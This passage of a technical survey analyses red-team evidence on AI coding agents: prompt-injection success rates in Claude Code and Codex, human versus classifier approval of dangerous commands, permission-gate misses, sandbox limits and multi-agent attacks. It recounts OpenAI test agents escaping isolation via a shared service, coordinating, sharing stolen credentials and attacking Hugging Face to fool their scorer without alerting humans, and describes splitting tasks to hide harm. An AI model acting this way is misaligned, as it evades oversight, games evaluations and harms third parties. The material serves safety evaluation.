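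In scripted tests, nobody is there to answer when auto mode returns to manual prompts. According to Anthropic's earlier account, Claude Code ended the process at that point. In the current version, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so an attack has more chances to succeed by another route.

### No successes in 720 attempts

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex against indirect prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack succeeded if the agent took an action that would have irreversibly harmed the user outside the test, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud.

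| Model | Permission mode | ASR per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Bypass permissions | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

With 720 attempts per model in each mode, Claude's average in bypass mode works out to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rates work out to 42 and 137 successes out of 720.

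The Claude results are stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. The models resisted almost every attack without the classifier, so the classifier had only about two successful attacks to prevent. The GPT-5.6 Sol results show more clearly what a reviewer can add, because Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 69%.

That reduction is smaller than OpenAI's own tests suggest. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving remote code execution, stolen secrets and external uploads. The figure falls to 90.2% when they include other categories such as destructive deletions, although they consider many of the additional misses too minor to block.

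One possible explanation is that some harmful actions never reached the reviewer. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser tool, connected through MCP. Codex sends a call to an MCP tool for review only if the tool's annotations or settings require approval. Its own browser feature, by contrast, asks for approval at each new website. Claude Code's classifier reviews outside tools by default. Anthropic's account doesn't include the tool's annotations, so the 5.83% could partly reflect how Trajectory Labs labelled the tool.

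The test did not include either company's own browser safeguards. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model rather than every safeguard in a deployed product.

Trajectory Labs also optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the models in the table, so a low rate shows resistance to attacks that transfer from another model. A real attacker could adapt an attack to Opus 5 in auto mode. In the chemistry study, an adaptive attack often succeeded against scaffolded models that had resisted direct requests.

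The comparison between companies has other weaknesses. The Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

As in the ten-trial memory tests, a score of zero leaves room for a higher true rate. Suppose every attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p. The probability that all 720 fail is (1 − p)^720, and setting this to 5% gives

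p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%

So a true ASR of 0.4% would still produce no successes in one evaluation out of 20.

But ten runs of one scenario are not ten different attacks. A model that ignores a planted email once will probably ignore it again. If the 72 scenarios are the independent units, the calculation becomes

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4%

On this reading, the attack could work in up to about 4% of similar scenarios even though the test found none. This bound is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a new attack would work. Testing three models doesn't tighten it much, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios. The 72 could also include an attack that works only one time in ten, since such an attack would fail in all ten runs about 35% of the time.

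Both bounds apply only if future attacks resemble the ones in the test. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, welcomed the results but asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an 80% success rate for an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

### The person who clicks "approve"

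The effect of manual approval depends on the person answering the prompts. Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

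Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers and the classifier missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. They caught six, which suggests the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to recognise.

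A simple formula shows what these catch rates could do to a red-team result:

ASR with a reviewer = ASR without a reviewer × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an agent with no reviewer carries out a planted command in 20% of runs. The ASR would be 17.3% with the average tester and 2.2% with the classifier. A script that approves every prompt would leave it at 20%, and one that denies every prompt would reduce it to zero. A report could give any of these figures except the classifier's 2.2% as the ASR in "manual mode". The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes one dangerous command per run and an agent that behaves the same way in every mode.

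People also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, but some of it could come from differences between testers unless the vendor randomized where the dangerous command appeared. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different sessions, and testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often.

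The artificial setting could have made the testers less careful than developers at work. They had no code of their own to lose, and they may reasonably have assumed that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. Knowing they were being evaluated could instead have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default.

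The gap is so large that none of this is likely to reverse the ranking for ordinary users and obvious dangers. But the study doesn't show what a careful reviewer would catch. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action manually, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Approval habits outside the study

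Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier reported 93%. The high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users approve carelessly, because most prompts concern routine commands, and a perfect reviewer would approve all of those. OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and OpenAI doesn't regard that as a sign of inattention. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so comparing the two rates doesn't show how many dangerous commands users miss.

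*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, gives some independent support to the tester study, though it doesn't measure a catch rate. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users of agents are more likely both to hear of incidents and to approve quickly. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

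*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt lacked the information needed for a sound decision. Some cases involved both problems. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, doesn't show the code inside the script. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often approval works.

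There is still little direct evidence about individual approval decisions. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on permission requests as they arise during development.

Many users avoid the prompts. Before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Testing in bypass mode therefore covers a common configuration, but an estimate of overall risk would need to weight each mode by its use.

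Anthropic also compared harm in real manually approved and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions, an action the user had not explicitly requested caused harm on the level of deleting rows from a production database.

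Unlike the tester study, this comparison uses real work, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own modes and may have chosen Manual for riskier tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes.

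### Why one gate missed 17% in one test and 81% in another

The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through. For auto mode, published figures range from under 6% to 81%, mainly because the tests covered different kinds of dangerous actions.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
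| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous operations tasks, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous operations tasks, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |

The first three rows come from Anthropic. The last two come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. Auto mode has changed since then, so the rows don't all describe the same version.

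Anthropic collected its 52 real cases from its employees' sessions. In each case, an employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterward, so the sample includes only actions that a person noticed. The sample is also small, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise it to overwrite the code's shared history.

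Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts to test for that kind of confusion. In each, the user asks the agent to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or remove stored files. The prompts vary in how precisely they name the target, how many things they could refer to, and whether the system is for development or production. Each environment contains targets the user authorised alongside similar ones the agent must leave alone. In one environment, the agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s.

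The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected a target outside the user's authority. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%). The classifier reviewed and passed 64 of the 115. The other 51 were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review.

Anthropic's 17% measures what the classifier lets through, so it is most comparable to the stress test's result for actions the classifier reviewed. There, the classifier missed 64 of 91, or 70.3%. Counting the unreviewed edits therefore accounts for about 11 points of the difference between the two headline figures. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the rest, although differences in how each team labelled actions as dangerous may also contribute.

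The classifier has difficulty with near-identical targets partly because it receives a job's name but not its owner. Missing information can't explain every error, since the overall false-negative rate was still 80.8% for the prompts with the most explicit commands.

The 51 unreviewed edits reveal a real gap, but the simulation probably exaggerates its size. Of these edits, 49 came from the task of removing stored files. When the agent couldn't find the expected command-line tool, it edited a project file that listed the stored objects, and the simulation treated this as deleting them. Editing a local list would not normally delete anything from a cloud storage service, although it could do damage in a project whose files control live infrastructure. Excluding that task lowers the false-negative rate from 81% to 64%, or 37 of 58 dangerous actions.

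Auto mode also looks less effective in results for complete tasks than in Anthropic's figures. The agent finished 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% in bypass mode, a difference of four tasks out of 128. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of the safe actions, compared with 0.4% in a sample of 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's employees.

The classifier became stricter when the environment looked more important. Moving from development to production systems lowered the false-negative rate from 88.1% to 74.7% but raised the share of safe actions blocked from 9.2% to 34.8%. A red team that labels its environment "dev" or "test" may therefore find the classifier more permissive than it would be on a company's production systems.

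Ji and colleagues attribute the 81% to a different workload and don't claim that it contradicts the 17%. Neither figure predicts the miss rate for a particular company, because its agents will face their own mix of obvious and ambiguous dangers. The stress test is more informative for teams that give agents vague instructions on shared systems, while Anthropic's sample is closer to incidents that experienced users notice.

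Anthropic has continued to change the classifier. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public, the share of Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to guide the changes. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

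Some dangers are hard for any reviewer to spot from the command alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which may delete rebuildable files in one project and source code in another, depending on the project's Makefile. The paper also tests six existing systems on tasks that hide destructive code inside an ordinary-looking tool. Harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the tasks, depending on the system.

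The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and reviews its effects. It lowered the rate to 7.8%. Auto mode was one of the six comparison systems, but the researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. The result therefore reflects auto mode's rules with other models, and may not carry over to the product Claude users have.

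### Restrictions outside the agent

Companies can also limit an agent through the operating system, which doesn't require a reviewer's judgment. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how such limits affect ordinary work. They ran 12 combinations of model and scaffold on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-shell work, with three trials per task.

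In the open condition, agents had full administrator rights, free internet access and a writable file system. A second condition removed the administrator rights. The strictest condition also limited network access to an approved list of sites and made most of the file system read-only. Agents learned of these restrictions only when an operation failed. In the standard Codex setup, by contrast, the prompt describes the sandbox.

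Under the strictest policy, every combination's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its cost rose the most. Excluding the seven tasks that the policy made impossible, success rates fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

The agents rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Agents that met a blocked network connection were denied network access an average of 10.5 times per run. In two tasks studied more closely, the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it.

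The effect of the restrictions also depended on the scaffold. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 points in Grok Build, its maker's scaffold, and by 13.9 in Codex. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell by 18.0 points in Codex and by 9.0 in Grok Build, where it had been much lower than in Codex before the restrictions. A company therefore can't predict how much its security policy will lower an agent's success rate if it considers only the model.

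*Permission Denied* measures lost performance and doesn't test whether the restrictions stop attacks, but its results affect how to interpret red-team tests in locked-down environments. A low ASR there may mean that the policy blocked the harmful act, the agent refused, or the agent ran out of time looking for another route. Logs of denied operations and the usual check on harmless tasks help separate these explanations. If testers keep a time limit they set for an unrestricted environment, they may count an attack as a failure when the agent only needed a few more minutes.

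## Single agents and multi-agent systems

Permission settings are harder to evaluate when a product splits a job among several agents, because one agent may be able to do something that another is not allowed to do. A multi-agent system is a group of agents, often copies of one model, that exchange messages or files while they work. Attacks have succeeded more often against some of these systems than against a single agent, and less often against others. The difference seems to depend largely on whether an attack has to get past every agent or only one.

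### Orchestrators, critics and peers

In one common arrangement, an orchestrator splits the user's request into subtasks and writes a prompt for each worker agent. The worker receives this prompt where a user's request would normally appear. If the orchestrator copies a planted instruction from a web page into a subtask, the worker receives it as part of the orchestrator's assignment, with no sign that it came from a third party.

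Workers also lose context, so one asked to collect the home addresses of five people may not know that the user wants to threaten them. But dividing the work can protect the user, since a developer can let one worker read web pages and another send email. An instruction planted in a web page then works only if the first worker passes it on and the second acts on it.

A critic reviews another agent's work, which gives the system a second chance to refuse. The critic's value depends on whether it notices what the first agent missed. Gringras's critic had almost no effect on pooled safety scores. In Huyut's simulated bank, the reviewer was a copy of the model it was checking, and it didn't fix the miscounted deadlines.

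Peer agents on a shared channel have no fixed coordinator. Each can read what the others post, so a planted instruction or a warning can spread to the whole group.

Adding agents can raise or lower an ASR. Suppose an agent refuses a harmful request 80% of the time, so a single agent complies in 20% of runs. If three agents must all cooperate, the request succeeds in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of runs. If an orchestrator can take a refused subtask to a second worker and then a third, the request succeeds in 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of runs. Both figures hold only if the agents decide independently. Copies of one model tend to refuse the same requests, which moves both figures closer to 20%.

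### Violations before the final answer

*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (May 2026) introduces HarnessAudit, a method for checking everything a group of agents does during a task. Its benchmark has 210 tasks in eight domains, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Each task has a team of three to seven roles, one of which coordinates the others. The users' requests are harmless, so the main results concern propensity.

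The rules specify which tools each role may use, which protected records it may open and what information it may share with whom. A healthcare coordinator, for example, might be allowed to assign work to a specialist but not to open private patient records. The agents see the goal, their role descriptions and their tools, but not the rules. After the run, a program checks the log of tool calls and messages against the rules.

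The benchmark reports adherence scores instead of violation rates. According to the paper's appendix, each score starts at 1 and loses 0.30 for every serious violation and 0.15 for every minor one, with a minimum of zero. The table gives the adherence and task completion scores for the ten configurations.

| Scaffold and model | Tools | Records | Information | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
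| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| OpenClaw, GLM 5V Turbo | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| OpenClaw, Kimi K2.6 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| OpenClaw, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
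| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Records were the weakest area in every configuration. GPT-5.4's score of 0.14 in Codex corresponds to at least 2.9 serious violations per task, and Gemini's score of 0.71 corresponds to about one.

These violations are less alarming than they sound, because the agents hadn't seen the rules and even an unnecessary tool call counts as a minor violation. An agent that opened three extra records to be thorough would lose points, and so would one that ignored an obvious limit. The scores mainly measure how far agents go beyond what their roles require when the scaffold doesn't stop them.

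Grading only the final answer would miss most of these violations. A healthcare team could open a private record without authority, pass the details to an agent that didn't need them and still book the right appointment. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest completion score, 0.82, but scored only 0.21 for records. Configurations with higher completion tended to have lower adherence, and violations increased with the number of actions. Some of that increase results from the scoring method, because repeated violations count in full and a longer run offers more chances to commit them.

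In the paper's results, the model seems to matter at least as much as the scaffold, although the paper concludes that scaffold design sets the ceiling for safe deployment. Averaged over the three areas, adherence in OpenClaw ranged from 0.34 for Opus to 0.77 for Gemini. Moving a model from OpenClaw to its maker's scaffold changed adherence less, raising it by 0.09 for Opus and 0.15 for Sonnet and lowering it by 0.19 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 took substantially more actions in Codex, which probably explains some of its drop. Each configuration ran each task only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

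The paper also compares teams with a single agent that has one role. The single agent scored 0.91 for tools and 0.85 for records, while teams scored 0.64 and 0.63. Penalties add up over everyone in a team, and the average team has 4.6 roles. If each member lost as many points as the single agent, a team would score about 0.59 for tools and 0.31 for records. The actual teams did better than that, so their lower scores may not mean that working in a group makes agents less careful.

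The teams did worse when judged by whether a customer's record reached the wrong agent, which matters to the customer in a way the average per agent does not. Teams can also break rules that don't apply to a single agent. Most of their information violations involved sending sensitive content to a permitted recipient, so restricting who may communicate with whom would have prevented few of them.

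### The same attacks on one agent and on a group

HarnessAudit's comparison concerns ordinary work. Several other studies ran attacks against both single agents and groups.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) used 180 facts to test what happens when a strong orchestrator sends a weaker model to read documents that an attacker has tampered with. When orchestrators read the documents themselves, they made two harmful revisions in 1,080 trials. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model, accepted one kind of forgery for 22 of the 180 facts when it worked alone. When an orchestrator delegated the reading to Haiku, the same attack succeeded for 20.

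The orchestrator therefore gave almost no protection against its worker's mistakes, perhaps because it received the worker's summary instead of the suspicious text. Many products use cheaper models as workers, so a red team that attacks only the main model could miss the easiest way to attack the system. Testing the weakest model alone would have predicted the group's failure rate well here (12% alone, 11% for the group). The experiment used one type of document and one run per fact, so this match may not hold elsewhere.

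*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested computer-use agents on OS-BLIND, a benchmark in which the user's instructions are harmless, and found that placing a model in a multi-agent framework consistently raised its attack success rate (ASR). Multi-agent frameworks also tend to complete more tasks, and the larger models in the study generally had higher ASRs. Some of the increase could therefore come from agents completing more of each task, including the harmful part. The increase would still matter to users whose files the agents damage.

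Multi-agent systems were sometimes safer than single agents. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) compared single agents with centralized groups, which have an orchestrator, and decentralized groups, in which agents hand work to one another. The centralized groups had higher attack success rates (ASRs) than a single agent on several benchmarks. But on SafeArena, a benchmark of harmful web tasks, two decentralized groups, Swarm (15.85%) and LangGraph (17.6%), had lower ASRs than the single agent.

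One possible reason is that the decentralized agents saw more of the conversation, so more of them had a chance to recognize the harm. But the advantage didn't extend to every kind of task. Frameworks with the same basic arrangement also differed widely, depending on how they planned, how much freedom they gave their workers and how they organized context, so "multi-agent" is too vague a description for a test record.

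*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) also found no arrangement that was safest everywhere, although the choice of arrangement could raise attack success by a factor of up to 3.8. Giving agents specialized roles was especially risky for models with weaker safety training, some of which completed about four times as many harmful tasks. The orchestrator divided the work without judging whether it was safe, and each specialist saw only a piece, so no agent assessed the whole request. Models with stronger safety training could often recognize harmful intent from a single piece. Sharing memory among peers helped agents notice dangerous code in one benchmark but coordinate on harmful tasks in another.

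A red team can check for this gap by giving each worker's model the full harmful request, then only the piece it would receive in the product. If the model refuses the full request but accepts the piece, splitting the task is hiding the harm. Longer safety training might help, but so would passing the user's original request to every worker. In Gringras's study, restoring the answer options similarly recovered most of the map-reduce loss for some models.

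### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

All of these experiments grouped agents on purpose. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing separately from one another formed a group on their own and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with tens of thousands of agents. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, but the agents installed software through the same internal service, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages for one another.

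Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

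Agents sent more messages sharing ideas and information than any other kind, about twice as many as questions and requests. They also shared code, test results and stolen credentials, and some passed their notes to others as they approached the end of their runs. The agents were peers, and nobody had designed the channel to have an orchestrator and workers, but one agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Recipients often delegated parts of the work further. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

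METR notes that the agents may have treated each other's messages as instructions. OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in some settings, but METR's investigation did not cover whether this training explains their behavior.

### Why the agents joined

METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible in this way. The agents believed that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check.

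The evidence on motive comes from the agents' written reasoning. METR used AI agents to analyze the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 joined at least partly to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, and for about 60 this was the main reason. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR's staff didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

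In its technical report, OpenAI describes the actions somewhat more mildly, as a byproduct of the models trying to solve the evaluation. The two accounts are compatible if "solve" means getting a passing score. METR's description is more useful to a tester, because an agent looking for a solution might stop once it learns that none exists, while an agent trying to fool the scorer has a reason to continue.

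The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided the activity was malicious and didn't take part. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

The agents occasionally restrained each other. One asked on the message board for permission to email a dataset's owner, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first appears to have dropped the idea. A critic in a designed system is supposed to raise such objections, but here the objection applied to one email while the much larger attack continued.

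### What one incident says about numbers

The incident shows that agents can communicate in a test meant to keep them apart. The internal software service was therefore part of the test configuration, even though a list of communication tools wouldn't have included it. The 700 agents that joined read the same messages and took assignments from one another, so counting each as a separate trial would greatly overstate the evidence.

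Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. This doesn't show that 90% of ordinary agents would follow their peers into an attack, because agents usually found the board while looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks. The figure mostly excludes agents that had solvable tasks or never looked for ways to cheat.

A large number of agents can also produce rare behavior without any communication. If an isolated agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, the chance that at least one of 1,200 succeeds is

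1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

Communication matters because it lets the other 1,199 agents use what one agent finds. METR also identified experiments that an isolated agent could not have carried out. Agents with little time left risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the outcome. Some of that information arrived only after the agent's run had ended. Even so, the agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

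There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the outcome was due to communication. OpenAI says the internal research model that drove most of the activity was trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of that training took place while an earlier unauthorized message board was available, so the model may have learned to communicate with other agents there. The agents ran without OpenAI's production safeguards, and METR thinks the missing cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions.

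The inclination to break out doesn't seem to have depended on agents working together. OpenAI describes an agent that was given an impossible spreadsheet task in training on May 8, four days before the first known message between agents. It tried to compromise the same software service to reach the internet and failed. A careful test of that agent might have revealed the inclination, but not what hundreds of agents could achieve by sharing their attempts.

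Researchers could measure the effect of communication by giving two securely contained groups of agents the same model, tasks and time limits, but giving only one group a message board. They could also show a single agent a board of prerecorded messages and vary how many peers appear to have joined an attack. If the agent joins as readily after reading one message as after reading 700, the invitation influences it more than the number of peers does.

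## Reasoning effort, sampling and number of attempts

A red team can keep the model, scaffold, tools and permissions fixed and still get a different result by attacking more times, changing the sampling settings or letting the model reason longer. Extra attempts can only raise the share of scenarios in which an attack works at least once. The effects of temperature and reasoning are harder to predict, because they have helped some models and hurt others.

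### From one attempt to many

Suppose an attack on one scenario succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A test normally has many scenarios, some easier to attack than others. If there are n of them, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score for the whole test is the average:

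pass@k = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

An attacker's success rate over repeated attempts depends on both the ASR per attempt and how the successes are spread over the scenarios. Suppose two agents both have an ASR of 2% per attempt. For the first, each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success in every scenario, so an attacker succeeds in 18% of scenarios after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. For the second, the attack always works in one scenario out of fifty and never works in the rest, so the rate is still 2% after 100 attempts and the developer has one vulnerability to fix.

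For a given average, pass@k is highest when every scenario has the same p. Putting the average ASR into the simple formula therefore gives an upper limit for repeated, independent attempts, and real agents fall below it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from the security firm Gray Swan, whose strong injection attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every scenario had the same p, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The three figures almost exactly fit a simple mixture in which 63% of scenarios have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the others have none, which would give a rate of 34% after ten attempts. Other mixtures would fit too, but all of them must include many scenarios that are very hard to break.

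Attack success also levels off with repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, an injection against the model in a graphical computer interface worked 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The model had extended thinking (Anthropic's name for reasoning before an answer) switched on and no extra safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 86% after ten attempts.

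The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives test results on an indirect prompt injection benchmark for one attempt and for 15. The last column below shows the result of applying the simple formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if all scenarios were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
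| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is roughly 15 times Opus 5's on one attempt and ten times Opus 5's after 15 attempts. Either ratio is a fair summary if the number of attempts is stated with it. The comparison between companies is less precise than the decimals imply, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and tested other companies' models through public services that may include some.

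In a more extreme case from the same system card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios against Opus 5 with thinking. It succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800, all in a single scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

The number of attempts can also reverse a comparison between settings. Attackers had 200 attempts at each coding scenario against Opus 5 and ten at each browser scenario. With thinking on, they broke it in 13 of 40 coding scenarios (33%) and 11 of 129 browser scenarios (9%), but the ASR per attempt was lower in coding (0.56%) than in the browser (3.70%).

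The formula is no longer an upper limit when the attacker learns between attempts. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the attacker optimizes its text directly against the scenarios, so its later attempts may well be better than its early ones, which would raise p during the test. At a temperature of zero, by contrast, a model tends to give nearly the same output to the same input, so repeating an identical attack a hundred times may amount to little more than one attempt.

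### One setting at a time

In 2025, government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran a joint exercise that is still the main study to vary an agent's run settings one by one. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers fraud and leaked information in one half and hacking in the other. The hacking half measured capability rather than safety, and it used two anonymous open models that are now at least a year old, so its results are useful mainly for showing which settings can change a score.

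The agents had to find hidden strings by solving security puzzles, 79 from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The standard setup used a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, ten runs per task, and Bash and Python tools.

**Temperature.** Raising the temperature makes a model pick unlikely words more often. As it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39.1%, while the number of different tool calls it tried rose by 141.7%. Temperature had little effect on Model F. This difference may have little to do with the models themselves, because only Model F ran with two other sampling limits (top_p of 0.95 and top_k of 64), which rule out the least likely words at any temperature. A test record that gives the temperature but not these limits is therefore incomplete.

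The detailed scores and the statistical analysis both indicate that Model E is the sensitive one, but the exercise's list of key findings swaps the two models and names Model F. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), repeats the swap.

In the half on fraud and leaks, South Korea's institute tested another model at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with five rounds at each, and found no significant difference in how often it behaved safely. This result is more relevant to a red team, although it covers only one model and the temperatures tested were lower than those at which Model E did worst.

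**Attempts.** Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks (49%) in some of its ten runs but not in others, and the same was true of Model F for 45 tasks (57%). A team that ran each task once would have recorded about half of the tasks as solvable or unsolvable when the model solved them only some of the time. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the average score fell over the first five runs and then levelled off, so after five runs the budget is better spent on new tasks.

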